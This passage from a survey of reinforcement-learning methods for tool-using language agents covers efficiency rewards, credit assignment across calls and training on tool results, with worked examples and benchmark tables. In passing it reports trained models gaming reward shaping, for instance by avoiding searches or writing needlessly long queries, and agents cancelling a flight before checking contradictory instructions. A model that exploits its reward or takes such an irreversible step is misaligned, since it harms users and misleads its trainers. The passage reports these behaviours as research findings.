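Here $c$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, $E$ is the share of the checklist that the run's tool results cover, and $S$ is the number of calls, with repeated calls counted twice. The constant $b$ gives a wrong answer some credit for evidence. Keeping $b$ below one third guarantees that every right answer outscores every wrong one. A larger $\gamma$ increases the penalty for calls. Training varies $\gamma$ together with a label in the prompt so that users can later ask for low or high effort.

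With a budget of three calls and $\gamma$ = 1, the reward works out as follows:

| Run | $u$ | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Right, two calls, all the evidence | 0.67 | 1.16 |
| Right, three calls, all the evidence | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Right, no calls | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Right, four different calls, all the evidence | 1.33 | 0.84 |
| Wrong, no calls | 1.00 | 0 |

Skipping the tools earns nothing extra, because the penalty for missing evidence is as large as the penalty for using the full call budget. But a lucky guess still scores higher than a careful run that goes one call over budget. The formula also gives a lucky guess the same score as an answer the model knew, since only tool results count as evidence.

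A group in which every attempt skips the tools and fails gives GRPO no signal. Ye and colleagues therefore add the recorded successful run to every group. With four such failures, each gets an advantage of −0.5 and the recorded run gets +2. Adding correct runs to groups didn't prevent the collapse described earlier on BFCL's multi-turn tasks. In CARE-PO, the recorded run usually scores below the group's average. When it does, the trainer sets its advantage to zero, so the run directly affects the model mostly when the model's own attempts are failing.

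With a conventional efficiency reward, a 27B model drifted towards making no calls partway through training, whereas CARE-PO kept calls well above zero at all three model sizes. On GAIA, a benchmark of long tasks with several tools, CARE-PO produced more successes with fewer calls than the untrained model in five of the six combinations of model size and effort level. In the sixth, it matched the untrained model's success rate with 58.6% fewer calls. But on four other sets of questions, the 9B model lost accuracy at both effort levels. CARE-PO therefore reduces the risk of suppressing needed calls but does not remove it.

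### When no call is right

Sometimes an agent should make no calls, for example when none of the available tools is relevant to the request. Zeng and colleagues found that leading models recognized this in only 80.2% of cases on BFCL, and open models in 62.5%. Some of the demonstration datasets compared earlier contain no such cases. *Synthesize and Reward* includes them in RL and gives a reward of 1 for making no calls and 0 otherwise.

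Agents using tools that change something also need to learn when to hold back partway through a task. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 263 pairs of tasks. The tasks in each pair differ in one detail of the request, the tools or the data, so that the agent should go ahead with one and refuse or ask a question in the other. An agent that always acts or always refuses gets half the tasks right, but never both tasks in a pair.

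The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both tasks right in 59.5% of pairs. On average, the models handled 80.6% of the tasks that called for action but only 59.1% of those that called for restraint. Being good at one did not make a model better at the other. When the reason to stop appeared only during the task, 74% of the failures came after a tool result had shown it.

Some agents cancelled a flight and only then noticed that the instructions for rebooking contradicted each other. The penalties above would do little to prevent this, because they are about the same for a cancellation as for a search. The harm to the traveller matters most here, and an extra search before the cancellation would have been well worth making. Paired tasks would suit training as well as testing, since an agent that always makes the call, or never does, can't earn the full reward on both tasks in a pair.

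## Dividing the final reward among the calls of a long run

GRPO normally gives every call in a run the same advantage, so it penalizes a good search in a failed run and rewards a needless repeated call in a successful one. Credit assignment means working out how much each step contributed to the outcome.

Some of these errors cancel out over many runs, because useful calls occur more often in runs that succeed. But a single call usually affects the outcome less in a longer run, so it takes more runs for the errors to cancel. They also cancel poorly if failed runs consistently contain more tool calls than successful ones.

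### When failed runs contain more tool calls

*When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) analyses this problem in a common multi-turn version of GRPO. This version counts each run's reward once per turn when computing the group's mean and standard deviation, so a run with six turns counts twice as much as one with three. Added up over all the turns in a group, the advantages come to zero. Added up over the tokens that form tool calls, they come to

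$$M\sigma\,(\bar m^{+} - \bar m^{-})$$

Here $M$ is the number of turns in the group, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards, and $\bar m^{+}$ and $\bar m^{-}$ are the average numbers of tool-call tokens per turn in correct and incorrect runs. The sum is negative whenever incorrect runs have more tool-call tokens per turn. This can happen even if most runs succeed, as in this invented group of four:

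| Runs | Turns per run | Tool-call tokens per run | Advantage | Sum over tool-call tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three correct | 3 | 60 | +0.82 | +147 |
| One incorrect | 6 | 240 | −1.22 | −294 |

Three of the four runs used tools and succeeded, yet the tool calls receive twice as much negative advantage as positive.

The same pattern appeared when a 3-billion-parameter model learned to solve maths problems by running code. Its accuracy rose at first, then fell below that of a reference model without tools. It kept using tools about as often as before, but a growing share of its calls failed to run. Meanwhile, incorrect runs had more tool-call tokens per turn than correct ones, and the gap widened.

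Two other factors made the imbalance worse. The trainer averaged the update over all tokens, which gave long runs more weight, and incorrect runs tended to be longer. In 73.6% of batches, this weighting turned a positive total for tool calls into a negative one. The model was also more likely to make another call after a failed one, so incorrect runs accumulated retries. If a retry worked but the final answer was still wrong, training penalized the successful retry too.

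This evidence doesn't prove that the negative totals caused the decline. Failed runs may contain more calls because the model was already struggling, and a negative total doesn't show that any particular call became less likely. A better test is whether correcting the imbalance helps. The proposed correction, Transition-Aware Credit Assignment (TACA), has three parts:

- If the average advantage of a group's tool-call tokens is negative, TACA raises all of them by the same amount until the average is zero. In the example, it adds 0.35 to each, giving +1.17 in the correct runs and −0.87 in the incorrect one.
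- It compares the average reward of runs that used tools with that of runs that answered the same question directly. If the tool runs did better, it raises the advantage of the marker that opens a tool call and lowers that of the marker that opens a direct answer. If they did worse, it does the opposite.
- It saves tool calls from successful runs and trains the model to reproduce them. This resembles the interleaved SFT that prevented collapse in the experiments described earlier.

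The table shows average accuracy on six maths benchmarks.

| Model | GRPO without tools | Multi-turn GRPO with tools | TACA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 28.33% | 28.63% | 33.24% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 36.37% | 39.90% | 43.51% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | not reported | 42.59% | 45.97% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | not reported | 13.61% | 15.17% |

For the smallest Qwen model, ordinary training with tools was hardly better than training without them, whereas TACA added almost five points. On WebShop, a simulated shopping task, TACA raised that model's success rate from 56.8% to 67.2%. Removing the first part of the method lowered the maths average by 3.0 points, which supports the idea that negative totals do harm. But removing either of the other parts lowered it by about as much, so the imbalance is at most part of the explanation.

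TACA's first correction also treats useful and useless calls alike. Telling them apart within a run requires some measure of the progress each call made.

### Credit from the probability of the known answer

If a task has a known answer, one such measure is the probability that a language model gives to that answer, based on everything in the run so far. A search that finds relevant evidence should raise it. Toolformer's filter used a similar comparison to select calls for web text, whereas the methods below score calls in the agent's own runs. If $p_k$ is the probability after the $k$-th call, the simplest credit for that call is

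$$c_k = \log p_k - \log p_{k-1} = \log\frac{p_k}{p_{k-1}}$$

Suppose the probability of the right answer is 0.05 before the agent searches.

| Call | Probability afterwards | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| First search | 0.20 | 1.39 |
| The same search again | 0.20 | 0 |
| Third search | 0.80 | 1.39 |

The credits add up to 2.77, the logarithm of 0.80/0.05. The intermediate probabilities always cancel, so the agent can't increase its total by adding pointless calls. The two useful searches receive equal credit because each made the answer four times as likely. They keep this credit even if the agent then misreads the evidence and answers wrongly.

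*CIGPO* (Dou, 2026) used this formula to train a 3B model to answer questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from more than one document. A frozen copy of the starting model supplied the probabilities. With GRPO alone, the model's F1 score, which measures word overlap with the right answer, rose from 0.252 to 0.430 after 50 steps. By step 150, every output had a format error, so all attempts received the same penalty and GRPO had no signal. With credit for each document read, the score reached 0.518 at step 200.

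Correct runs received an average credit of 4.06 and incorrect runs 2.10, which suggests that many incorrect runs also found useful evidence. But the experiment was small, and GRPO compared only two attempts per question, so identical rewards were more likely than in the usual larger groups.

### IG-Search

A change in probability from one turn to the next can also reflect what the model wrote in between. To isolate the effect of the documents a search returned, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *IG-Search*, replaced them with documents retrieved for other questions. The credit for a search is

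$$\mathrm{IG} = \log p(a^* \mid \text{real documents}) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\log p(a^* \mid \text{random documents}_j)$$

where $a^*$ is the known answer and $N$ is 3. The logarithms are averages per token, so answers of different lengths are comparable. The agent's own model supplies the probabilities. In one example, the question asks for the father of the founder of modern experimental psychology. The log-probability of the right answer, Maximilian Wundt, was −1.82 with the real documents and averaged −3.54 with random ones, so the search earned 1.72. Repeating a search should earn little, because the documents from the first search stay in the context in both versions.

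The trainer multiplies the credit by 0.3, divides it among the tokens of the search query, and adds it to their ordinary advantage. Other tokens keep only their ordinary advantage. In tests with a 3B model, the version that compares real documents with random ones averaged 43.0% over seven sets of questions. The version that compares them with no documents averaged 40.3%, no better than training without the extra credit. Removing the documents also shortens the context, which can change the probability for reasons unrelated to the search.

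The best competing method, GiGPO, compares actions that different runs took from the same state, and it scored 42.1%. With the 7B model, IG-Search scored 47.9% and GiGPO 47.2%. GiGPO was well ahead on Bamboogle, which has only 125 questions, but behind on the other six sets at both sizes.

IG-Search also provides a signal when every attempt at a question fails, which happened on 58% of questions at the start of training and 10% at the end. One question asked who directed the film that won the 1994 Academy Award for Best Picture. All five attempts were wrong, but one attempt's first query found a document naming the director and earned a credit of 1.58. Another attempt searched for "best picture movies" and earned 0.08.

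The model can exploit this credit in at least two ways. If searches with negative credit receive the full penalty, it learns to avoid searching, and average accuracy falls to 39.1%, below the result without search credit. Liang and colleagues therefore reduce negative credits to a tenth of their value. If every query token receives the full credit, the model writes needlessly long queries, and accuracy falls to 40.8%. Dividing the credit by query length removes that incentive.

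### TRACE

Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, worked with longer searches, in which an agent can make up to 60 calls to search, open documents and find text in them. A frozen copy of the starting model scores the known answer after each call. TRACE measures how much of the remaining gap to certainty each call closes:

$$d_k = -\bar\ell_k + 0.1, \qquad \delta_k = \log\frac{d_{k-1}}{d_k}$$

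Here $\bar\ell_k$ is the average log-probability per answer token after the $k$-th call. A call that halves the gap $d_k$ earns 0.69, however large the gap was, so reducing it from 0.2 to 0.1 earns much more than reducing it from 5.1 to 5.0.

These credits still do not reflect delayed effects. For example, a search may return only links, and the answer becomes likely only when the agent opens one. TRACE therefore averages each call's credit with those of the next two calls, with weights of 1, 0.8 and 0.64. The table applies these rules to the earlier example, assuming a one-token answer.

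| Credit | First search | Repeated search | Third search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in log-probability | 1.39 | 0 | 1.39 |
| TRACE, each call alone | 0.59 | 0 | 1.67 |
| TRACE, with the next two calls | 0.68 | 0.74 | 1.67 |

Here the look-ahead has the unwanted effect of giving the repeated search more credit than the first one. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that with look-ahead the credits no longer cancel exactly, so pointless calls can add to the total. TRACE also adds a share of the final advantage to the credits of calls near the end of a run. It then multiplies the result by 0.2 and adds it to the ordinary advantage, so the final answer still matters for every call.

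Tao and colleagues trained their agents on synthetic questions about a fixed collection of documents. BrowseComp-Plus also uses a fixed collection, while the other three benchmarks in the average require agents to search the live web.

| Model and test | Untrained | GRPO | TRACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, BrowseComp-Plus | 7.2 | 30.0 | 35.6 |
| 4B, average of four benchmarks | 13.4 | 29.5 | 34.0 |
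| 30B, BrowseComp-Plus | 8.4 | 36.4 | 42.6 |
| 30B, average of four benchmarks | 16.7 | 32.5 | 38.1 |

Most of the improvement over the untrained models comes from ordinary GRPO, but TRACE adds about five points to both averages. On BrowseComp-Plus, the 4B model scored 32.4 with the plain change in log-probability and 35.5 with TRACE's formula. The longest look-ahead that Tao and colleagues tested lowered the score to 28.9, below GRPO alone. These variants had one training run each, so small differences between them mean little.

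### Where the answer's probability misleads

All these methods require a known answer, and they work best if it is short. A flight booking has no answer string to score, and a correct software patch can take many forms. Tao and colleagues note that the probability of one particular patch might be a poor measure of an agent's progress towards a correct one.

The scoring model may also give the correct answer a high probability before the search. On a question about when the Eiffel Tower was completed, the IG-Search model gave 1889 a log-probability of −0.18 with random documents and −0.42 with the right ones, because the right ones also mentioned other years. A sensible search therefore earned −0.24. To avoid such penalties, IG-Search ignores credits between −0.5 and 0.5. Without this filter, average accuracy fell from 43.0% to 41.6%. But the filter also removes any reward for checking an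 uncertain answer from memory if the check changes the probability only slightly.

A higher probability also doesn't prove that the evidence is right. Suppose the correct fare is $214 and a search returns a different, non-refundable ticket at the same price. Seeing "$214" in the result could make the model more likely to produce the correct number, even though the result is for the wrong ticket.

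The gains are also less consistent in another group's tests. *Self-Induced Outcome Potential* (Hu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) compared GRPO with IGPO, an earlier method that rewards increases in the known answer's probability. On seven sets of search questions, IGPO scored 36.9% to GRPO's 37.1% with a 4B model, and 40.1% to 38.8% with an 8B model. The benefit may depend on search length, since dividing the reward matters less when an agent makes few calls.

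### Concentrating credit or spreading it evenly

When a task requires changes to a database, a program can also measure progress by checking after every turn how many of those changes the agent has made. Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested in *Coverage, Not Targeting* whether crediting the turns that made the changes improves training.

The researchers used retail tasks from τ²-bench and an agent with 14 billion parameters. In each repetition, they trained separate copies of the agent on the same batch of runs, changing only the reward or how they distributed it. They measured the effect of the first training update, because after that each copy would produce different runs. The table shows the share of required database changes that the agents got right on new tasks, averaged over five repetitions (four in the last row).

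| Reward and where the credit goes | Required changes correct |
|---|---|
| No training | 52.2% |
| Complete success or failure, every turn | 48.4% |
| Partial progress, every turn | 56.3% |
| Partial progress, turns that made progress | 51.0% |
| Partial progress, random turns | 51.3% |

Rewarding partial progress helped, but only when every turn received credit. Crediting only the turns that made measurable progress was no better than crediting turns chosen at random.

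Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the checker, which measures progress by changes to the database. In 98% of runs, all the measured progress came on a single turn, when the agent wrote its changes. A successful run also needed earlier calls to look up the customer, the order and the replacement product, and the median successful run made eight calls. Concentrated credit gave these lookups no credit because reading a record doesn't change the database. Moving the credit to a random turn also left most of the necessary calls without credit.

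The same pattern appeared on BFCL's multi-turn tasks, where the checker inspects the state after every turn. Compared with spreading the credit evenly, giving it to the steps visible to the checker lowered success by 3.6 points, and giving it to random turns lowered success by 3.4 points. For a different agent, based on Llama, crediting the visible steps lowered success by an average of 4.8 points over 32 repetitions.

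These comparisons have a complication. The even spread gave every turn the full advantage, whereas the concentrated versions divided one advantage among a few turns, so the even spread handed out more credit in total. Zhou and colleagues therefore ran another test with the Llama-based agent, giving each run the same total credit in every version. The differences in success from an even spread, averaged over 20 repetitions, were:

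| Turns that received the credit | Difference |
|---|---|
| One turn | −4.8 points |
| About three steps visible to the checker | −1.7 points |
| The same number of random turns | −0.3 points |
| All five or six tool calls | +1.0 points |

When the total credit is equal, only the loss from putting it all on one turn is clearly larger than chance variation, so the evidence against spreading it over three turns is weak. The usual even spread assigns a larger total, which added another 3.3 points.

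### Do the findings conflict?

The coverage study conflicts less with IG-Search and TRACE than its title suggests, because Zhou and colleagues moved a fixed amount of credit from some turns to others, while IG-Search and TRACE keep the ordinary final advantage on every call and add to it. With these two methods, a search that earns no extra credit in a successful run therefore still gets the same positive advantage as under GRPO.

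Unlike a database check, the probability of a known answer can show immediately that a search was useful. In a simple simulation, Zhou and colleagues found that targeted credit worked better than an even spread only when a checker could score about 80% of the necessary steps separately. They estimate that the τ²-bench checker can separately score about 15% of these steps and the BFCL checker about 40%. An answer's probability might cover more, at least in search tasks. However, when they gave a real 8B agent's trainer extra information about which lookups were correct, targeted credit still did no better than an even spread, so only the simulation supports the 80% threshold.

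Both studies also suggest that credit should reach the calls that prepare for visible progress. In one version, Zhou and colleagues credited each turn with all the progress made from that turn onwards, so earlier lookups shared the credit for a later database change. Over five repetitions, this scored 4.5 points higher than crediting only the visible steps and about the same as spreading credit evenly. TRACE's look-ahead similarly passes credit back from the opening of a document to the search that found it.

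The coverage study raises the possibility that the extra credit in IG-Search and TRACE helps partly because any variation between runs gives GRPO something to learn from when all the answers are wrong, and not only because the credit goes to the right calls. The main experiments on the two methods don't rule this out. Zhou and colleagues recommend testing it by giving the same credits to random turns. In a related test on IG-Search, adding the credit to every token in the run instead of only the search query lowered accuracy from 43.0% to 41.3%. This shows that it matters which tokens receive the credit, but it doesn't compare a good search with a random one.

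The study also covers only one update, while IG-Search trained for 200 steps. An early disadvantage could grow or disappear over that time.

### Feedback from the user's next message

A user's replies can provide evidence of an agent's progress even when there is no reference answer. If the agent asks a traveller which date they prefer and the traveller supplies it, the question was probably useful. If the traveller objects to a proposal, the preceding steps may have gone wrong. Zhao, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction*, turned such reactions into credit for everything the agent had done since the user's previous message.

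In one training setup, another language model plays the user. With each message, it also labels its own reaction, and the agent never sees the label. Confirming something, supplying requested information or closing the conversation counts as +1. Asking for clarification, challenging a proposal or changing one's mind counts as −1, and a vague reply counts as 0. The trainer compares these scores with those of other runs at the same point in the conversation, multiplies the result by 0.5, and adds it to the ordinary advantage.

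Zhao and colleagues also tested the credit in the wrong places. The table shows one training run of an 8B agent for each version.

| Extra credit | Average of nine domains | Telecom tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.70% | 30.26% |
| From the reaction to the agent's preceding steps | 39.37% | 47.37% |
| From a reaction one message out of place | 33.92% | 29.39% |
| With its sign randomized | 32.66% | 26.32% |

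Here the right placement made a clear difference, unlike in the coverage study, probably because the reactions contain information about steps that a database check can't detect, and the agent keeps its ordinary advantage. But this evidence is weaker than the repeated comparisons in the coverage study because each version was trained only once.

The main results average three training runs. The extra credit raised the nine-domain average from 34.7% to 40.6% for the 8B agent and from 42.5% to 52.7% for a 14B agent. Most of the gain came from the two telecom domains, where users carry out steps on their own phones and report what happened. Without those domains, the average gain was about 2.7 points for the 8B agent and 0.4 points for the 14B agent.

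This method still needs a checker, because the final reward depends on the database. Real customers also don't provide the private labels, so a deployed system would have to infer them from the messages. Users can react only to what they know. If an agent wrongly says that a fare is refundable, the traveller may confirm the booking, and the agent would get +1 for the mistake.

### Using the agent's own answers

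Hu and colleagues went further and trained search agents without using known answers at all. Their method, Self-Induced Outcome Potential (SIOP), has the agent attempt each question several times and groups the final answers by meaning. Larger groups receive more weight, on the assumption that an answer the agent reaches repeatedly is more likely to be right. The credit for a turn in a run that ends with an answer from group $c$ is

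$$r_k = q(c)\,\big[\log p_k(c) - \log p_{k-1}(c)\big]$$

where $q(c)$ is the weight of the group and $p_k(c)$ is the agent's support for it after turn $k$, estimated from a few sample answers. The final turn also earns a reward based on $q(c)$. If there were only one group and it contained the known answer, the credit would be the same change in log-probability as in the earlier example.

Suppose an agent makes eight attempts to find the cheapest refundable fare. Five attempts return $214, two return $189 and one returns $240. Before any adjustment, the weights for these answers are 0.625, 0.25 and 0.125. If a run ends with $214, a search that raised the probability of that answer from 0.05 to 0.20 receives 0.625 × 1.39, or 0.87. If a run ends with $189, a search that raised the probability of $189 by the same amount, from 0.05 to 0.20, receives 0.35.

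The table shows average accuracy on the same seven sets of questions.

| Method | Uses known answers | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Yes | 37.1% | 38.8% |
| IGPO | Yes | 36.9% | 40.1% |
| Reward for matching the majority answer | No | 34.4% | 37.4% |
| Reward according to how common the answer is | No | 35.3% | 37.7% |
| SIOP | No | 36.0% | 38.8% |

SIOP did slightly better than the other methods that don't use known answers and came close to GRPO. Adding up its credits and giving the total to the whole run lowered the 4B model's accuracy from 36.0% to 35.1%, so dividing the credit among turns accounts for some of the gain.

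The most common answer may be wrong. If the correct fare is $189 and five attempts made the same mistake, SIOP gives the most credit to searches that led towards that mistake. To reduce this risk, Hu and colleagues use another language model to rate how well the tool results support each answer, and adjust the weights by that rating. Removing this adjustment lowered the 4B model's accuracy to 34.7%. The adjustment can help when the agent has misread good evidence, but it does not protect against a silent failure. If the airline's server did not apply the refundable filter, its results could appear to support $214 in all five runs.

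## Training on tool results or masking them

The credit methods described above apply to text that the model wrote. Tool results can also make up a large part of a run, but most trainers use a loss mask to exclude them from the update. Some recent methods do train on tool results, using a separate objective that doesn't depend on the reward.

### One turn under the mask

Suppose the agent reasons briefly, calls `search_flights`, receives four flights and then answers. The token counts below are invented.

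| Text | Source | Tokens | Mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning: the cities and date are clear, so search | Model | 12 | 1 |
| The call, with its four values | Model | 48 | 1 |
| The list of four flights | Airline's server | 300 | 0 |
| The answer, at the start of the next turn | Model | 60 | 1 |

Every token has its own entry in the mask. In the call, `BOS`, `DEN` and even the closing brace each get a 1. In the list, every flight number, fare and comma gets a 0. Leaving out GRPO's clipping, the loss for a run with advantage $A$ is

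$$L_{\text{policy}} = -\frac{A\sum_t m_t \log \pi_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})}{\sum_t m_t}$$

where $m_t$ is the mask entry for token $x_t$. Only the model's 120 tokens contribute. Without the mask, five sevenths of the terms would come from text the server wrote.

The mask doesn't hide the list from the model, which still needs it to find out that the fourth fare is non-refundable. Training can also improve how the model reads the list, because the same weights process the list and produce the answer. The model just gets no practice in writing such a list itself. (*Masking* has another meaning in *Masking Stale Observations Helps Search Agents -- Until It Doesn't* (2026), which studies removing old results from the context, so that the agent sometimes has to search again.)

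With masking, a token counts toward the loss only if the agent wrote it. If the agent copies "$214" from a tool result into its answer, only the copy counts. *R-Search* (2025) uses this by having the model write out the relevant evidence from the documents it retrieves. The trainer masks the documents but trains on the evidence, so the model can learn to select relevant information.

### The case for masking

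Once the agent has requested a flight search, changing the model's weights can't make the server return better flights. Applying the advantage to the tokens in the returned list of flights therefore adds a term to the update that is unrelated to increasing reward.

In the earlier group of four attempts, the first and fourth runs got the same list, but the fourth misread it, so the first run's advantage was +1.73 and the fourth's was −0.58. Without a mask, training would make the list more likely in the first run and less likely in the fourth, although it was equally accurate in both. On balance, the model would learn to produce those flights and fares.

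In *RETOOLSQL*, Kakkar, Dhir and colleagues (2026) raise this concern about an agent that answers questions by querying databases. They argue that training on the returned rows would reward memorizing database contents and corrupt the update with "tokens the model never chose". They also expect masking to protect against leaks between the training and test databases.

In *Tool-Star*, Dong, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a 3B model to use a search engine, a web browser and a code interpreter, and tested the effect of removing the mask. A run scored −1 if its format was wrong, 0 if only the answer was wrong, and up to 1.1 if both were right. Without the mask, the reward quickly fell to −1 and stayed there, so the model had apparently stopped following the required format, much as in the collapse on BFCL's multi-turn tasks.

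Dong and colleagues say that *Agent models* (2025), an earlier study with a single tool, did not have this problem, and they suggest that results from several tools make training less stable. But masking has also helped agents with only one tool. *Search-R1* (2025) reports steadier training and better scores when the retrieved text was masked. In *ZeroSearch* (2025), a 3B model averaged 36.07% on seven sets of questions with the mask and 34.53% without it. This loss is modest compared with Tool-Star's collapse, so the harm from not masking seems to vary a lot between setups.

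### Predicting results as a separate objective

A trainer can keep the mask on the policy loss and add a second loss for the tool results:

$$L = L_{\text{policy}} + \lambda L_{\text{result}}, \qquad L_{\text{result}} = -\frac{1}{|O|}\sum_{t \in O} \log \pi_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Here $O$ is the set of result tokens and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second loss. $L_{\text{result}}$ falls as the model gets better at predicting what each call returns. The deployed agent never has to write a tool result, but learning to predict results may also help it choose calls, since both tasks use the same parameters.

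This differs from removing the mask because $L_{\text{result}}$ does not include the advantage. The table shows the weight on the result tokens in the four flight attempts for $\lambda$ = 0.05, before averaging over tokens.

| Attempt | Policy loss without a mask | Separate objective |
|---|---|---|
| Correct search, correct answer | +1.73 | +0.05 |
| Cities swapped | −0.58 | +0.05 |
| Wrong date | −0.58 | +0.05 |
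| Correct search, list misread | −0.58 | +0.05 |

The separate objective treats every result as a true record of what followed the call. From the run with the swapped cities, the model can learn that a search from `DEN` to `BOS` returns flights leaving Denver. The results therefore provide a training signal even when all four attempts fail.

### ECHO

*ECHO* (Shrivastava, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2026) applied this objective to agents that work in a terminal, where the model types commands and the computer returns text such as file contents and error messages. With an 8B model, often fewer than 15% of attempts succeeded, so GRPO alone provided little training signal. ECHO computes both losses from the same pass through the model, with no extra runs. It leaves out the harness's standard warnings about malformed calls, which the model memorized within about 60 training steps.

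The table compares 500 steps of GRPO with 500 steps of ECHO. The held-out tasks come from the same collection as the training tasks. Terminal-Bench 2.0 is a harder public benchmark.

| Starting model | Held-out, GRPO | Held-out, ECHO | Terminal-Bench, GRPO | Terminal-Bench, ECHO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 54.9% | 63.7% | 2.70% | 5.17% |
| Qwen3-8B after SFT on demonstrations | 63.5% | 73.1% | 7.64% | 7.87% |
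| Qwen3-14B | 60.3% | 65.0% | 5.17% | 10.79% |

ECHO roughly doubled two of the Terminal-Bench scores, but the counts are small. With five attempts at each of 89 tasks, the 8B model went from 12 successes to 23, and the version already trained on demonstrations went from 34 to 35. The gains are more convincing on held-out tasks, where ECHO without demonstrations matched GRPO preceded by SFT on about 15,000 demonstrations.

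The models also became better at predicting terminal output, including output from commands that a different model had chosen. For the 8B model, average loss per output token on held-out tasks fell from 0.29 to 0.07, whereas GRPO alone barely changed it.

The method is sensitive to $\lambda$. Values from 0.01 to 0.05 worked, and smaller ones had too little effect. At 0.1, the agent's performance stalled or fell. At 0.2, training could collapse into runs whose output was predictable but useless. Repeatedly listing the same empty folder would produce such output. $L_{\text{result}}$ doesn't directly reward choosing predictable commands, so the collapse probably happens because the two losses compete for the same weights.

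In another experiment, Shrivastava and colleagues took an 8B model already trained with ECHO and continued training it on $L_{\text{result}}$ alone, without the reward. At the best point in this training, success had risen by 3.8 points on the held-out tasks and by 10.0 points on a set of Python tasks, but had fallen by 3.9 points on another set of terminal tasks. For the unfamiliar tasks, they kept only runs in which every call was valid, because otherwise the model mostly learned to predict the results of its own malformed calls. They suspect that the method failed on the last set because the output in those tasks was less closely tied to the agent's commands.

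### Predicting results during supervised fine-tuning

Trainers usually mask tool results in SFT too. Zhang, Makhija and colleagues (2026) tested whether they should in *Don't Mask the Environment*. They fine-tuned Qwen3 models on 50,000 recorded terminal runs, in which tool results made up about 45% of the tokens. One version, ActionSFT, learned to predict only the recorded agent's text, while the other, ActObs, also learned to predict the terminal output, with equal weight on every token. Both then went through the same GRPO training, with tool results masked.

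The table shows the share of Terminal-Bench 2.0 tasks that the models solved in a single attempt, on average, and the share they solved at least once in 16 attempts.

| Training | 4B, one attempt | 4B, 16 attempts | 8B, one attempt | 8B, 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ActionSFT | 4.5% | 16.9% | 9.2% | 24.7% |
| ActObs | 4.4% | 18.0% | 7.9% | 22.5% |
| ActionSFT, then GRPO | 5.6% | 18.0% | 12.3% | 23.6% |
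| ActObs, then GRPO | 7.2% | 19.1% | 11.0% | 27.0% |

Before RL, predicting the output brought no clear benefit. After RL, the 4B ActObs model did better on both measures. The 8B model succeeded less often on a single attempt but solved 24 different tasks instead of 21. On code-editing tasks unlike those in training, ActObs followed by GRPO raised single-attempt success from 9.7% to 13.9% at 4B and from 12.7% to 14.2% at 8B.

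Zhang and colleagues offer two connected explanations, one of which is exploration. RL tends to concentrate probability on a few successful ways of acting, but the ActObs model kept more variety, especially in the later parts of a command, such as options and file paths. RL also moved the ActObs model less far from its starting point. Making the ActionSFT model's choices more random did not close the gap over 16 attempts, so the kind of variety seems to matter.

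The other explanation is that ActObs preserves the model's knowledge of what commands do. ActionSFT left the model worse at predicting terminal output than before fine-tuning. At the start of SFT, the updates for actions and for results pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.83. Within 20 steps the similarity fell to about zero, so learning the actions no longer helped the model predict the results.

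In the same experiments, the 8B ActionSFT model solved fewer tasks in a single attempt after training with ECHO than with GRPO (9.6% against 12.3%), but more over 16 attempts (25.8% against 23.6%). In ECHO's own experiments, the Terminal-Bench score after SFT was nearly unchanged. Together, these results suggest that ECHO adds less on unfamiliar tasks once a model has learned from good demonstrations.

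### Whether the predictions have to be right

A model trained to predict results may improve for reasons other than better predictions. Che, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*, examined this with a 7B model in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. The model predicted the result of an action and received a reward based on how closely its prediction resembled the real result. One control compared the prediction with a result from a different step, and another set the reward by coin flip.

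| Training | Correct predictions | Success, allowed actions listed | Success, no list |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.75% | 11.48% | 0.02% |
| True results | 57.00% | 37.30% | 8.95% |
| Mismatched results | 27.25% | 34.55% | 14.52% |
| Random reward | 52.75% | 30.41% | 14.34% |

Random rewards produced almost three quarters of the gain from true results when the allowed actions were listed. Both controls did better than true results without the list. All the trained agents compared more alternatives before acting and got stuck in loops less often, which could explain much of the improvement.

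This is a reason for caution about ECHO and ActObs, but it doesn't refute them, because Che and colleagues rewarded predictions instead of adding a separate loss to RL on real tasks. ECHO's comparison with GRPO also shows that ordinary RL did not produce the whole gain. A closer test would run ECHO with terminal output from unrelated commands.

Zhang and colleagues tried something similar during SFT. The 8B model's single-attempt success fell from 7.9% to 3.7% when they paired commands with output from other runs, but stayed at 7.9% when they used unrelated production logs. They report these controls only before RL, and the benefit of ActObs appeared only after RL, so it is unclear how much of that benefit depends on learning the true results.

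### From terminals to search engines and databases

Both ECHO and ActObs trained models on terminal output, much of which can be predicted from the command and what the agent has already seen. If an agent writes a file and then displays it, a good model can predict nearly every word. But it can't predict next Friday's fares, even if it has learned how the airline's search tool works. *How do World Models and Policies Compose in LLM Agents?* (2026) includes an even harder case from τ²-bench, in which the result to predict is a customer's reply that they don't have their order number.

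*Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested result prediction outside terminals with a method called PaW. PaW replaces the usual loss, $-\log p$, with $1-p$, because the usual loss concentrates on unpredictable details such as product names and identifiers. For a token with probability $p$, the gradient with respect to the token's logit has size $1-p$ under the usual loss and $p(1-p)$ under PaW's. If the model gives a fare's first digit a probability of 0.01 and the word "refundable" a probability of 0.5, the usual loss's gradient is about twice as large for the digit as for the word, whereas PaW's is about 25 times as large for the word as for the digit.

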